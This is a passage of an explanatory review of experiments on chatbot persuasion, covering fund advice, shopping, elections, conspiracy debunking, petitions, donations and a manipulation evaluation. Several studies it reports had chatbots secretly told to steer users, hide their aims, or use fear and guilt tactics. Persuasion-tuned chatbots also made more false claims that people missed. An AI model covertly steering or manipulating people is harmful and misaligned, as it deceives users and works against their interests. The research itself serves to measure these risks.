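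The chatbot easily misled even people who usually chose well. Among those who invested at least 67 units a round, 87.7% picked the better fund without advice, but only 48.4% did when the neutrally presented chatbot promoted the worse one. Greubel and colleagues infer that financial literacy alone may not protect people from biased advice. But they also suggest that many of these investors may have just chosen the fund with the lower percentage fee, which was the better one for them. If so, the chatbot mostly talked people out of a rule of thumb, which is probably easier than talking them out of a conclusion they had worked out themselves.

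Very little money was at stake in the experiment, although it looks like a test of a weighty decision. A pound was worth 400 units. If the index performed as expected, the worse fund would have cost someone who invested 100 units a round about 6 pence, and it would have cost nobody more than about 9 pence. It made sense for investors to trust the adviser rather than spend ten minutes checking the fees. They would have a much better reason to check with a real pension, although real fees are often harder to compare.

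Some evidence suggests that people make the same mistake with real money. Greubel and colleagues cite a study of brokers who sold customers inferior versions of otherwise identical investments when they earned more by it. The brokers were human, but the study suggests that people sometimes follow bad advice even when the stakes are high. Few customers have strong attitudes toward a particular fund, so even a decision about their life savings may depend on a weak preference.

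### Paying more for a T-shirt

People in the book experiment could only choose which book to take and whether to swap it for a fixed sum. Zac and Gal tested whether a chatbot can make people spend more. They gave 265 people a €15 budget to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep whatever they didn't spend. Some used ordinary search, some used ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, and some used a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them toward more expensive products.

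People who used the chatbots spent more than people who used ordinary search. The increase was largest with the steering version, at just over €1 on average. One likely reason for the higher spending is that the chatbots recommended well-known brands, while Amazon's search favours its best sellers. The steering version also suggested that a slightly more expensive black T-shirt might last longer. The products chatbot users bought had no better Amazon ratings, although ratings are a crude measure of quality.

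The shoppers didn't notice the steering. They also found the task harder and reported less trust than people who used ordinary search, so the chatbots didn't need their trust to influence what they spent.

This result goes a little further than the book experiment, because the shoppers could have kept the extra euro they spent. But they had to buy something, and the researchers had given them the budget. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the groups averaged only about 66 people. We can't tell from an extra euro spent on a T-shirt whether a chatbot could persuade someone to buy a car they can't afford.

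### Defaults and bigger decisions

The chatbots influenced people partly by changing how the options looked. Behavioural scientists have studied much simpler versions of this, called nudges, for decades. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without forbidding any option or changing its cost much. That research can help us judge whether such influence extends to more important decisions.

One of the best-known nudges is the default, the option people get if they do nothing. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, pooled 58 comparisons with 73,675 participants. The average effect was d = 0.68, about three times the typical effect of a message on attitudes. For yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised the share of people who chose it by about 27 percentage points.

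Nudges can affect important decisions as well as trivial ones. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a study in which employees were 50% more likely to join a retirement savings plan when their employer enrolled them automatically. But automatic enrolment can work without persuading employees that saving is a good idea. Many may already want to save but never get round to filling in the form. Others may have no view about the plan and assume their employer has chosen something sensible.

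The effects varied widely. The default clearly increased uptake in 46 of the 58 comparisons, had no clear effect in 10, and reduced uptake in 2. Defaults worked better for consumer choices than for environmental ones. This may be because people have stronger attitudes about the environment than about most products, but the studies also differed in many other ways.

The time people take to decide may matter too. In *The Limits of Defaults*, White and colleagues (2021) pooled four new experiments with four earlier pilots. Defaults had a larger effect when people decided quickly, and little or no effect when they took longer. If this holds more widely, defaults should be weaker for decisions that people think over carefully. The retirement plan may be an exception because many employees never actively make the decision.

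Nudges also tend to show larger effects in academic journals than in everyday government work. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared published experiments with 126 trials by two large American nudge units, teams that use behavioural research to improve government services. The average nudge raised uptake by 8.7 percentage points in the published experiments and 1.4 points in the government trials.

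DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication explains about 70% of this gap. The typical published experiment had only 484 people in each treatment group, according to an earlier version of their paper, while the typical government trial had about 10,000. In a small experiment, a modest effect usually looks like chance, so researchers are less likely to publish it unless luck has made it look bigger. Most of the remaining gap comes from differences in the nudges. For example, the government teams relied more on letters and emails, while academics relied more on in-person contact.

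This gap can't be applied directly to defaults, because DellaVigna and Linos left them out of their main comparison. The government teams had changed a default in only one trial. Jachimowicz and colleagues looked for missing studies and found no sign that selective publication had inflated their average, but their test is unreliable when effects vary this much.

The book experiment is less open to this criticism than most small studies of nudges. The researchers published their plan in advance, and a difference of 34 percentage points between groups of 400 is far too large to be luck. A more serious concern is that the effect might be smaller when people spend their own money and can read reviews elsewhere.

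Even if nudges do work on important decisions, they may do little to change political loyalties. A ballot paper doesn't arrive with one party already ticked, and for many voters the party they have always supported is the nearest thing to a default. Whatever keeps employees in a pension plan may also keep these voters with their party. Defaults can still affect what people do for a party. For instance, a party that renews memberships automatically will probably keep more members, including some who no longer plan to vote for it.

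## Chatbots that argue about candidates, policies and conspiracy theories

Unlike most readers in the book experiment, voters usually have a favourite before they talk to a chatbot, so political experiments look like a harder test of what chatbots can do. In many of these experiments, a short conversation changes people's answers by more than a campaign advert would. But many of the attitudes were political only in topic, and the researchers had usually paid people to have the conversation.

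### Famous and less famous candidates

In December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues published an experiment in *Nature* that they had run before the 2024 American presidential election. More than 2,300 participants said which candidate they preferred and why. They then spent about six minutes talking to a chatbot that was given their explanations and randomly assigned to argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump.

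Likely Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* puts this at about four times the average effect of adverts tested in 2016 and 2020. Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot moved a little over 2 points toward him. When Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by up to 10 points.

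Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) quotes David Rand, a senior author, as saying that about one in 25 Americans changed their answer about how they would vote, as did about one in 10 Canadians and Poles. Those shares are much larger than the one voter in 800 whom a campaign contact persuades near a general election, but some people change their answers without talking to a chatbot, and these people gave theirs right after the conversation. Rand points out that intentions aren't votes, and only about a third of the American effect remained a month later.

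The gap between the countries may be because Americans had stronger attitudes toward their candidates. By late 2024 they had been hearing about Trump for nine years, whereas Mark Carney had been prime minister of Canada for only nine days when the 2025 campaign began. In the weighted average from the first section, six minutes of argument would get less weight when a voter had already heard nine years of news about a candidate.

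Two other results support this explanation. Lin and colleagues also had chatbots argue about legalising psychedelic drugs, and according to the website Brewminate, these conversations moved Americans by 10 to 14 points, so Americans aren't generally harder to persuade than Canadians or Poles. The pro-Harris chatbot also had a larger effect than the pro-Trump one, which fits Broockman and Kalla's finding that messages about Biden worked better than messages about the more familiar Trump.

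Neither result is conclusive. The two American chatbots argued with different voters, and Trump supporters may differ from Harris supporters in other ways. Party loyalty may also be stronger in the United States than in Canada or Poland, in which case the candidates' fame would matter less. A better test would compare famous and little-known candidates within one country, such as Canada or Poland, where a newcomer to electoral politics faced a well-known rival.

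PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated* reports that even strong partisans shifted their views. The chatbots most often took a polite approach and offered evidence, and they were much less persuasive when the researchers told them not to use facts. Rand thinks this counts against the view that motivated reasoning makes people ignore unwelcome facts.

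People may also be less defensive with a machine. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more open to an opposing message when they thought an AI had written it. A chatbot isn't a member of the other party, so conceding a point to it may feel less like losing to a rival.

A committed voter's view of a presidential candidate is probably among the most entrenched attitudes in these experiments. A Trump supporter whose preference for Harris rises from 10 to 14 out of 100 will still vote for Trump. The people who switched probably started closer to the middle and may never have been strongly loyal.

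### Facts, training and personal data

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) varied the chatbot to find out what makes it persuasive. The study involved 76,977 people in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot for about nine minutes on average, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

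The researchers gave each chatbot one of eight strategies. Chatbots told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, while those told to provide facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

Some strategies that psychologists have recommended did worse than the simple instruction, including deep canvassing and moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of values the listener already holds. The result for deep canvassing is surprising because stories worked better than arguments alone when canvassers went door to door. Perhaps a chatbot's stories are less persuasive because it has no life experiences to draw on. Or perhaps stories help reduce prejudice against a group of people, while facts help change opinions about something like a planning rule.

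Training also affected how persuasive the models were. The researchers built a reward model, a program that predicts how much a reply will change someone's mind, and used it to choose the best of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the effect of a small free model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial model, so a campaign wouldn't need the largest model. Larger models were generally more persuasive, but a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them added only about 1.6 points. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, similar in size but trained differently, differed by 3.5 points.

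Personal data made the chatbots only slightly more persuasive. They received people's initial opinions and reasons, and in some versions their age, party and other details. Using this information added 0.43 points on average, and no method of using it added more than 1 point. Replying to someone's objections may already provide most of the benefit of tailoring, because people reveal what matters to them as they talk. If so, a firm with thousands of facts about every voter would have only a small advantage over one that lets the voter speak.

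The changes that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make more of their claims false. GPT-4o and human fact-checkers examined 466,769 claims to measure this. Accuracy may have fallen because a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of accurate ones.

It is less clear how much the conversation itself contributes. Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking to a chatbot was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from the same model. Argyle and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 argue with Americans about immigration and schooling, and found no clear advantage for an interactive conversation over a generic message. Tailoring didn't help much either. According to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026), the shifts were roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and every version used the same facts and claims. So conversations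 may persuade mainly because they leave room for more facts.

Few of the 707 British issues probably involved entrenched attitudes. A person can hold strong views on immigration, but hardly anyone holds them on hundreds of separate policies, and Converse's interviews suggest that many people invent an opinion when a survey asks for one. A chatbot that supplies 25 facts about such a policy may be helping people form an attitude for the first time. About 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, so participants weren't merely being polite when they answered, but they may still have held their opinions weakly.

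### Chatbots against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with four groups of experienced human persuaders. The first three of its four studies concern political attitudes. In these studies, 4,055 people had 16,088 text conversations with a human persuader, an AI system or, as a control, a chatbot that avoided politics.

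The groups included ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament that had started with 1,154 competitors, and professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. There were also 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten British policy positions that everyone would argue for, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved people on a 100-point scale, and how much further the AI moved them.

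| | Effect of the humans | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary people** | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| **Tournament winners** | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| **Professional canvassers** | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| **Elite debaters** | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| **Elite debaters after coaching** | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked at what it would have written in their place. They then made about 50% more claims per conversation, but the improvement in their results could easily be due to chance. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders exceeded the AI's average.

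The AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. It sent 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did only as well as the coached debaters. The AI's advantage might therefore be smaller in speech, where the other person could interrupt before it finished 300 words.

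Chatbots were more persuasive when they made more claims, whether or not the claims were true. People who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to suspect that the chatbot had lied or made things up. They may have thought carefully about the claims and still missed the false ones, since few people can check a statistic about housing from memory.

Among people who initially opposed the position they heard, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. Many of these changes could have been small, since a person who moves from 45 to 55 counts as much as one who moves from 5 to 95. If many opponents started just below the midpoint, an ordinary shift of 13 points would carry a lot of them across. Some would also have crossed it without any persuasion, because people rarely give exactly the same rating twice.

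The debaters had also picked positions they expected to argue well, and they would not have chosen issues on which everyone had already made up their mind. The AI's lead was larger among people who initially agreed less, but somewhat smaller among those who knew more about the issue. People who already know the main facts have less to learn from 37 claims.

More recent models seem to be persuasive on American issues too. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven of them on 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign adverts. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. The models argued about issues on which the parties have something in common, so we can learn little from the study about persuasion on the issues that divide partisans most.

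### Ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and their co-authors asked participants for their opinions again. The 2,782 who answered had talked to an AI or a human 5 to 10 months earlier, typically 10. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (uncertainty range 0.4 to 3.3). The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could easily be zero.

The elaboration likelihood model predicts that attitudes last longer when people have thought carefully about the arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues suspected that the AI's long, rapid messages left people less time to think of objections. If so, the AI's effect should have faded faster than the humans', but 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with only 5% of the humans'.

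This comparison is a weak test of the model because both percentages are very uncertain. Between about 3% and 26% of the AI's effect may have lasted, and between 0% and about 26% of the humans' effect. The study could have produced these results even if the share that lasted was twice as large for the humans as for the AI.

The size of the fall may be more informative. People said that the AI made strong arguments and taught them a lot, which sounds like the central route, yet about six sevenths of its effect disappeared. They may have been impressed by the number of claims, which counts as a cue in the model, and so had few reasons left to defend the new opinion once they had forgotten the conversation. But the model includes no prediction of how long a well-considered attitude should last, and ten months of news could weaken one of those too. To find out, researchers could keep the number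 of claims fixed and vary their quality, as Petty and colleagues did with the five reasons to buy a razor.

The decay matters less to a campaign in the last week before a vote. To build lasting loyalty, a persuader would need people to keep agreeing to more conversations.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A chatbot that people already use every day could slant its answers when they bring up politics, without having to start the conversation itself. Joshua Kalla, whose earlier work with David Broockman measured the effects of canvassing, tested this in a field experiment. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups.

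For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used the same kind of chatbot without the secret instructions. A third group used an ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade them.

| | Change in attitude (standard deviations) | Change on a two-way policy question (percentage points) |
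|---|---|---|
| **Eight weeks of covert persuasion** | 0.034 | 1 |
| **One open conversation** | 0.36 | 21 |

On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, the covert effect would be less than 1 point and the open one 9 points, which makes the open conversation about as persuasive as those in the British experiments. One open conversation was enough to shift about a fifth of the participants on the policy question, so their attitudes can't have been very entrenched. This makes the small covert effect much more informative, because we can't easily attribute it to unusually stubborn participants or a chatbot that argued badly.

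The covert chatbot may have had no effect. With about 1,050 people in each group, a simple comparison has a margin of error of about 0.09 standard deviations, although adjusting for people's earlier answers would reduce it. Either way, an experiment this large makes it very unlikely that the covert chatbot was even half as persuasive as the open conversation.

The average effect of 0.034 is about 9% of the 0.36 for an open conversation. If a covert conversation works as well as an open one, that average could arise if roughly one person in eleven had one full conversation about the policy and the rest never raised it. But it could also arise if everyone raised the topic several times and the chatbot's hints barely affected them. The difference matters because, in the first case, someone who discusses politics with a chatbot every evening might be quite easy to influence.

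Timing could also explain part of the gap. The open conversation came after the weeks of ordinary use, while the effects of covert arguments from the first week had weeks to fade.

Hidden persuasion did work in the book experiment, where the topic was certain to come up. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe gives a chatbot no natural opening to discuss taxes. A chatbot that brought up taxes anyway would reach more people, but they would be more likely to notice and stop using it.

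Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots can't force anyone into an open argument. This seems right for people who seldom talk about politics. But the experiment covers one economic policy and one custom-built chatbot over two months, and people may trust an assistant more after using it for years. An effect of 1 percentage point, if real, could also decide a close referendum if a popular chatbot pushed every user in the same direction.

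### What chatbots already do with political questions

Estimates of how many American adults have used AI for election information range from 8% to 40%, depending on how pollsters ask. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Princeton University's CITP Blog, 2026) examined the answers such people get. In the days before the 2026 midterm elections, 160 ChatGPT users in five states asked it the same questions from their own accounts, both with and without its memory of past conversations.

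With memory on, the answers leaned slightly more toward the user's own party, by about 0.1 points on a seven-point scale. ChatGPT told people how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The results are preliminary and rely on ratings by two AI systems, but they suggest that ordinary use is more likely to reinforce people's loyalties slightly than to threaten them. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, a preprint from May 2026, also predicts that AI will mostly reinforce people's existing political habits.

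### The price of a conversation

Chatbots might still change elections if campaigns used them to argue with voters openly. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), by Zhongren Chen and colleagues, estimates what this would cost. A voter has to receive a message before accepting it, and the paper separates these two steps, which most experiments combine. Its estimate is $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with about $100 for traditional campaign methods, according to Simon's *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026).

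It may seem odd that a nearly free technology should save so little. But the campaign still has to find voters who will talk. Suppose it spends $3 on adverts and messages for each voter who starts a conversation, and 5% of those voters change their minds:

Cost per persuaded voter: $3 / 0.05 = $60

If the chatbot's replies cost another 5 cents per conversation, the total rises to $61. Making the replies free would save only a dollar. Making the chatbot twice as persuasive or finding voters for $1.50 each would halve the cost.

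The result also depends on when researchers count someone as persuaded. If only a third of the voters in this example still held their new view on polling day, each lasting change would cost $180, about the same as the $170 per vote estimated for television adverts. These figures come from different methods, so small differences between them mean little.

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes candidates who used chatbots to text voters before the midterms, mostly to learn what they cared about and sometimes to change their minds. One firm said that 3 million texts had led to 35,000 conversations with its AI. If 4% of those conversations changed a vote, as in Lin and colleagues' American experiment, the firm would have won 1,400 votes, or about one for every 2,100 texts. It may have won fewer, because people who reply to a campaign's texts often support it already.

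### Where the persuasion has gone

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that results from studies haven't carried over to the real world. Tadepalli reasons that if every campaign and intelligence agency has access to better persuaders than the best humans, we should be able to see the effects by now.

The midterms offer some support for this. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that spending on AI-generated adverts rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to more than $187 million. Republicans sponsored most of the adverts, but Democrats won easily. Three groups of accounts linked to China were active on X before the election, but they drew attention mostly within their own circles.

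An election result is a poor test of persuasion, though, because nobody knows how the election would have gone without the adverts. The Republicans might have lost by more. Many of the adverts were altered pictures or scenes too absurd to believe, which have little in common with a 14-minute exchange of arguments. If chatbots had changed the votes of half a percent of the electorate, ordinary polls couldn't have detected it. The lack of visible effects is good evidence against the most dramatic predictions, but weak evidence against small effects.

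Kalla's experiment appeared eight days after Tadepalli's essay and is much better evidence because it has a control group. It also suggests that chatbots in the real world may struggle to get people's attention. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) note in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most research on AI persuasion measures attitudes when participants have no choice about seeing the message. Simon argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. A conversation can therefore be very persuasive to the people who have it and still change few votes.

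Attention may not stay scarce, however. People who come to rely on one assistant for news, shopping and work may raise political topics with it far more often than Kalla's participants did. A campaign could also pay people to talk to a chatbot, as Broockman and Kalla paid Fox News viewers to watch CNN, but this would be expensive, and the effects might again fade once the payments stopped.

### Conspiracy theories, old and new

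In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people who believed in a conspiracy theory to describe it and their evidence for it, then had GPT-4 Turbo answer that evidence. Participants' belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

These beliefs were stronger than most policy opinions, and the believers were often confident and could list reasons. But a conspiracy theory is largely a claim about facts, such as who planned an attack or whether a moon landing took place. Someone can stop believing it without changing party or deciding that their values were wrong, and perhaps without their friends noticing. Also, after a drop of a fifth, a person who started at 80 out of 100 is at 64 and still leans toward the theory.

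A newer experiment with GPT-5.2, *Just the Facts* (2026), tested which parts of the conversation reduce belief. When the chatbot had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments, belief fell by only 3.8 points on a 100-point scale. This was the only version of the conversation that clearly did worse than the standard one. Belief fell by 9.1 points when the chatbot told people beforehand that it would try to persuade them, and by 13.8 points when it kept its replies as short as it could. These figures compare belief before and after the conversation, so some of each drop might have occurred without any argument.

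The result for short replies seems to conflict with the debater experiments, where limiting the AI's length took away its whole advantage. The reason may be that the debating AI lost more of its factual claims. The limit removed about two thirds of them and reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 points, while the short replies about conspiracies contained only about a third fewer claims. If persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, so that each extra claim adds a little less, losing a third should reduce the effect by about 1.5 points. The uncertainty in *Just the Facts* is barely wide enough to include a loss of that size. It's also possible that a believer needs to hear only the few facts that answer their own reasons, while someone with no firm view of a policy is impressed by a long list.

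If conspiracy theories became harder to dislodge as they aged, chatbots should work best soon after an event. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes a test of this with 1,514 Americans who held conspiracy beliefs about the 2024 attempt to assassinate Trump or the 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. In the days after each event, some talked to a chatbot about their theory, some read a 15-item fact sheet, and a control group discussed whether cats or dogs make better companions.

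The chatbot reduced belief by about 7 points compared with the control group, and was five to seven times as effective as the fact sheet. The drop was smaller than in the 2024 study, where a belief rated 80 would fall by 16 points, even though people had held the new beliefs for a few days at most. Rand's explanation is that decades of research have produced answers to the old theories, whereas investigators still knew very little about the shootings. So how far a belief moves may depend more on how much good evidence there is against it than on how long someone has held it. The comparison is rough, though, because the studies also used different models and participants.

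The Trump experiment had an unexpected result two months later, after a second attempt on Trump's life. People who had talked to the chatbot had about half the odds of thinking that the authorities would hide the truth about it. They may have become more cautious about conspiracy theories in general, rather than just giving up one. The follow-up to the Kirk experiment was less conclusive.

Chatbots have also led people to adopt conspiracy theories, according to research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues. People who know the evidence may be harder to persuade of a false theory, but the debater experiments suggest that few people can tell a false claim from a true one during a conversation.

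### Certainty and moral values

Most of these experiments measure which side people are on and how far, but reveal less about how firmly they hold that position. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* examines firmness more directly. Its 1,968 participants discussed prominent political issues with GPT-4, which tried either to strengthen or to weaken the views they had stated. GPT-4 succeeded only at weakening them. People with firm views may have had little room to become firmer, and they had probably already heard the best arguments for their own side.

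Weakening an attitude might make later messages more effective. In the first section's example, a person at 30 whose view has a weight of 19 moves by 2.5 points after a message in favour of 80. If an earlier conversation had reduced that weight to 9, the same message would move them to (9 × 30 + 80) / 10 = 35, twice as far. A series of conversations could therefore have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, if the doubt lasts from one to the next.

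Moral values are probably the hardest thing for a chatbot to change with facts. Suppose one voter opposes the death penalty because she thinks courts often execute innocent people, and another opposes it because he thinks all killing is wrong. A chatbot with good evidence that such executions are rare might change her mind, but he could accept the same evidence and still have no reason to change his position.

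Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI changed people's moral stances, but a stance can change because a person's factual beliefs change or because their values do. A voter who learns that executions are less error-prone than she thought changes her view of the death penalty without changing her values. Moral reframing appeals to values the listener already has, so it doesn't aim to change them either.

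Argyle's experiments on immigration and schooling may come closer to testing moral attitudes, since many Americans see these issues as matters of right and wrong. Opinions shifted by 2.5 to 4 points, well below the 10 or so common on British policies. But the experiments used an older model and a fixed set of facts, so moral conviction may not explain the smaller shifts.

Researchers could test this fairly cheaply. They could ask the standard question about moral conviction before the conversation, compare people who score high and low on the same issue, and survey them again months later. They should also ask people why they hold their new position. If the voter who thought all killing was wrong now thinks some killing is justified, and still thinks so after hearing the case against it, the chatbot will have changed a value and not just a belief about the courts.

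## Petitions, donations and investments: getting people to act without changing their minds

A campaign that wants signatures or donations can look for people who already agree with its cause but have never acted on it. Chatbots seem to be good at getting people to take small actions, but the arguments that change opinions most don't necessarily produce the most signatures.

### Signing a real petition

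*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 adults in the UK. The researchers assigned each participant one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, the voting system and the treatment of pigs. Most participants then talked for about seven minutes to a leading AI model instructed to get them to sign without revealing that aim. A control group talked to a chatbot about something unrelated, such as recycling.

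To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. The researchers counted only those who completed every step.

The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, in September 2025, and by 19.7 points in the second, in March 2026. The effects on attitudes were modest by comparison. In the second experiment, support for the petitions rose by 0.15 standard deviations, which would be just under 4 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25.

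The first experiment also measured other acts. The conversations made people 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave a donation with the organisation behind the petition when they could switch it to another charity. People also gave the organisation 4.9 percentage points more of their own bonus, or about 8 pence. They could raise more money by clicking on the screen up to 100 times, but the conversations added only 2.3 clicks, and that effect was no longer clearly different from zero when the researchers left out a petition about child poverty. The most tedious act may have been the hardest to encourage, although clicks and signatures are difficult to compare.

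The control group hadn't discussed the petitions, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from the chatbot's arguments and how much came from spending seven minutes on a cause with a chatbot pushing for a signature. A third group, in which the chatbot described the petition and politely asked people to sign it, would have helped separate the two.

### Persuasion and mobilisation

The researchers gave the chatbots different strategies to find out what makes people sign. In the first experiment, chatbots told to provide facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for chatbots given one of 200 other persuasion prompts. But both groups of chatbots increased signing by a similar amount, about 12 percentage points for those told to provide facts and 13 for the others.

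The second experiment compared eight strategies. Providing facts about the issue was again among the best ways to change attitudes, but it increased signing the least, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act increased it by 21.2 points. The most effective chatbot, which could use any mix of the strategies, increased it by 23.7 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the explanation may be the difference between persuasion, in the narrow sense of changing people's minds, and mobilisation. When they separated people who had already supported the petition from everyone else, attitudes had changed mainly among the non-supporters, while signing had risen mainly among the supporters. They hadn't planned this analysis, so it needs repeating, but the pattern would explain the other results.

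Attitudes can determine who is willing to act even when a chatbot doesn't change them. Suppose people rate a petition from 1 to 7 and sign only if their rating is at least 6. A chatbot that moves an opponent from 2 to 4 has changed his attitude considerably, but he still won't sign. Another chatbot tells someone about the petition who would already rate it 6 but hadn't heard of it, and she signs. Her attitude hasn't changed, but she wouldn't have signed if it had been less favourable.

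One of the eight strategies raised support for the petitions by only 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically nothing. Yet it must have raised signing by at least 16.2 points, because every strategy did. It may still have changed other beliefs. For example, someone who already supported a ban on facial recognition might have come to believe that signing a petition about it was worth the trouble.

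### How much the missing correlation shows

Conversations that changed attitudes more did not reliably produce more signatures, as they should have if changes in attitude were what made people sign. The correlation between the effect on attitudes and the effect on signing was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that studies of AI persuasion that measure only attitudes may be misleading about behaviour.

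These correlations rest on very few data points, because each combination or strategy counts as one. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.47 to 0.55 for the first correlation and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second. With eight strategies, a correlation must be above 0.7 to be statistically significant, so the second experiment could easily have missed a fairly strong one.

A correlation is also hard to find when one of the two quantities barely varies. All eight strategies increased signing by 16 to 24 points, perhaps because they all included the same basic instruction to get a signature. The first experiment had only about 430 people in each combination, so chance alone could have shifted each estimate by 2 or 3 points and hidden any small differences between the strategies.

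However, the same few data points were enough to show that the more people said they had learned from a type of conversation, the more it had changed attitudes, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments. The correlations between learning and signing were −0.15 and −0.16. If attitudes and signing had been as closely linked as attitudes and learning, the researchers would probably have noticed, but a moderate link is still possible.

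The results for factual information are better evidence that opinions and signatures respond to different things, because they compare large groups of people instead of a few averages. A campaign that chose its strategy by surveying people's opinions might well have chosen facts, the least effective of the eight strategies at getting signatures. It would still have got about two thirds of the effect of the best strategy.

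Participants were paid to have the conversation, and signing had little downside beyond a few more emails. As with the political chatbots in the previous section, a campaign might find it much harder to get people to talk to a chatbot.

### Raising money for Save the Children

The last of the experiments comparing AI with debaters and canvassers was a fundraising contest. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had text conversations with 2,547 people, while 341 others discussed something unrelated. Participants in both groups could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Claude had instructions to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves rather than about the problem.

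The canvassers raised donations by 6.6 percentage points of the bonus (about 7 pence per person), and Claude raised them by 21.3 points (about 21 pence). Most of Claude's advantage seems to have come from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with Claude, but Claude's donors gave about 13 points more of their bonus than the canvassers' donors did.

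The canvassers in the contest couldn't use their voices or talk to people face to face. Donors were also deciding what to do with a £1 bonus they had just received. AppcoUK's real campaign had raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, about £36.50 each. Someone who gives away 80 pence of a bonus might not give £36.50 of their own money, and the researchers acknowledge that the stakes were low.

About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and again let them donate some of it. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. The follow-up could have missed a small effect, since the margin of error for Claude's original effect was nearly 5 points and the follow-up probably included fewer people. But most of the original 21-point effect had clearly disappeared.

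If the persuasion wears off, it matters less for a donation or a signature than it would for an opinion. A charity keeps the donation even if the donor later feels less generous, and the signature stays on the petition. A charity that depends on monthly donations would have more reason to worry.

### Investments, policies and supplements

People aren't supporting a cause when they invest in a fund or buy a health supplement, so a chatbot may have to change what they think of the product. Google DeepMind tested this with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments, in which the company's Gemini 3 Pro model argued for one of two investment funds, one side of a public policy debate, or one of two supplements.

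Two versions of the chatbot had the same hidden goal. The researchers told one to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. They told the other not to deceive people and gave it no instructions to manipulate them. A third group of participants read a set of cards instead of talking to a chatbot. The cards were also one-sided, so the experiments compare the chatbots with other persuasive material.

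The table shows some of the results, calculated from the researchers' counts. The figures for people who switched include only those who initially preferred the other option.

| | Cards | Chatbot | Chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Switched to the promoted fund** | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| **Invested their bonus** | 52% | 60% | 62% |
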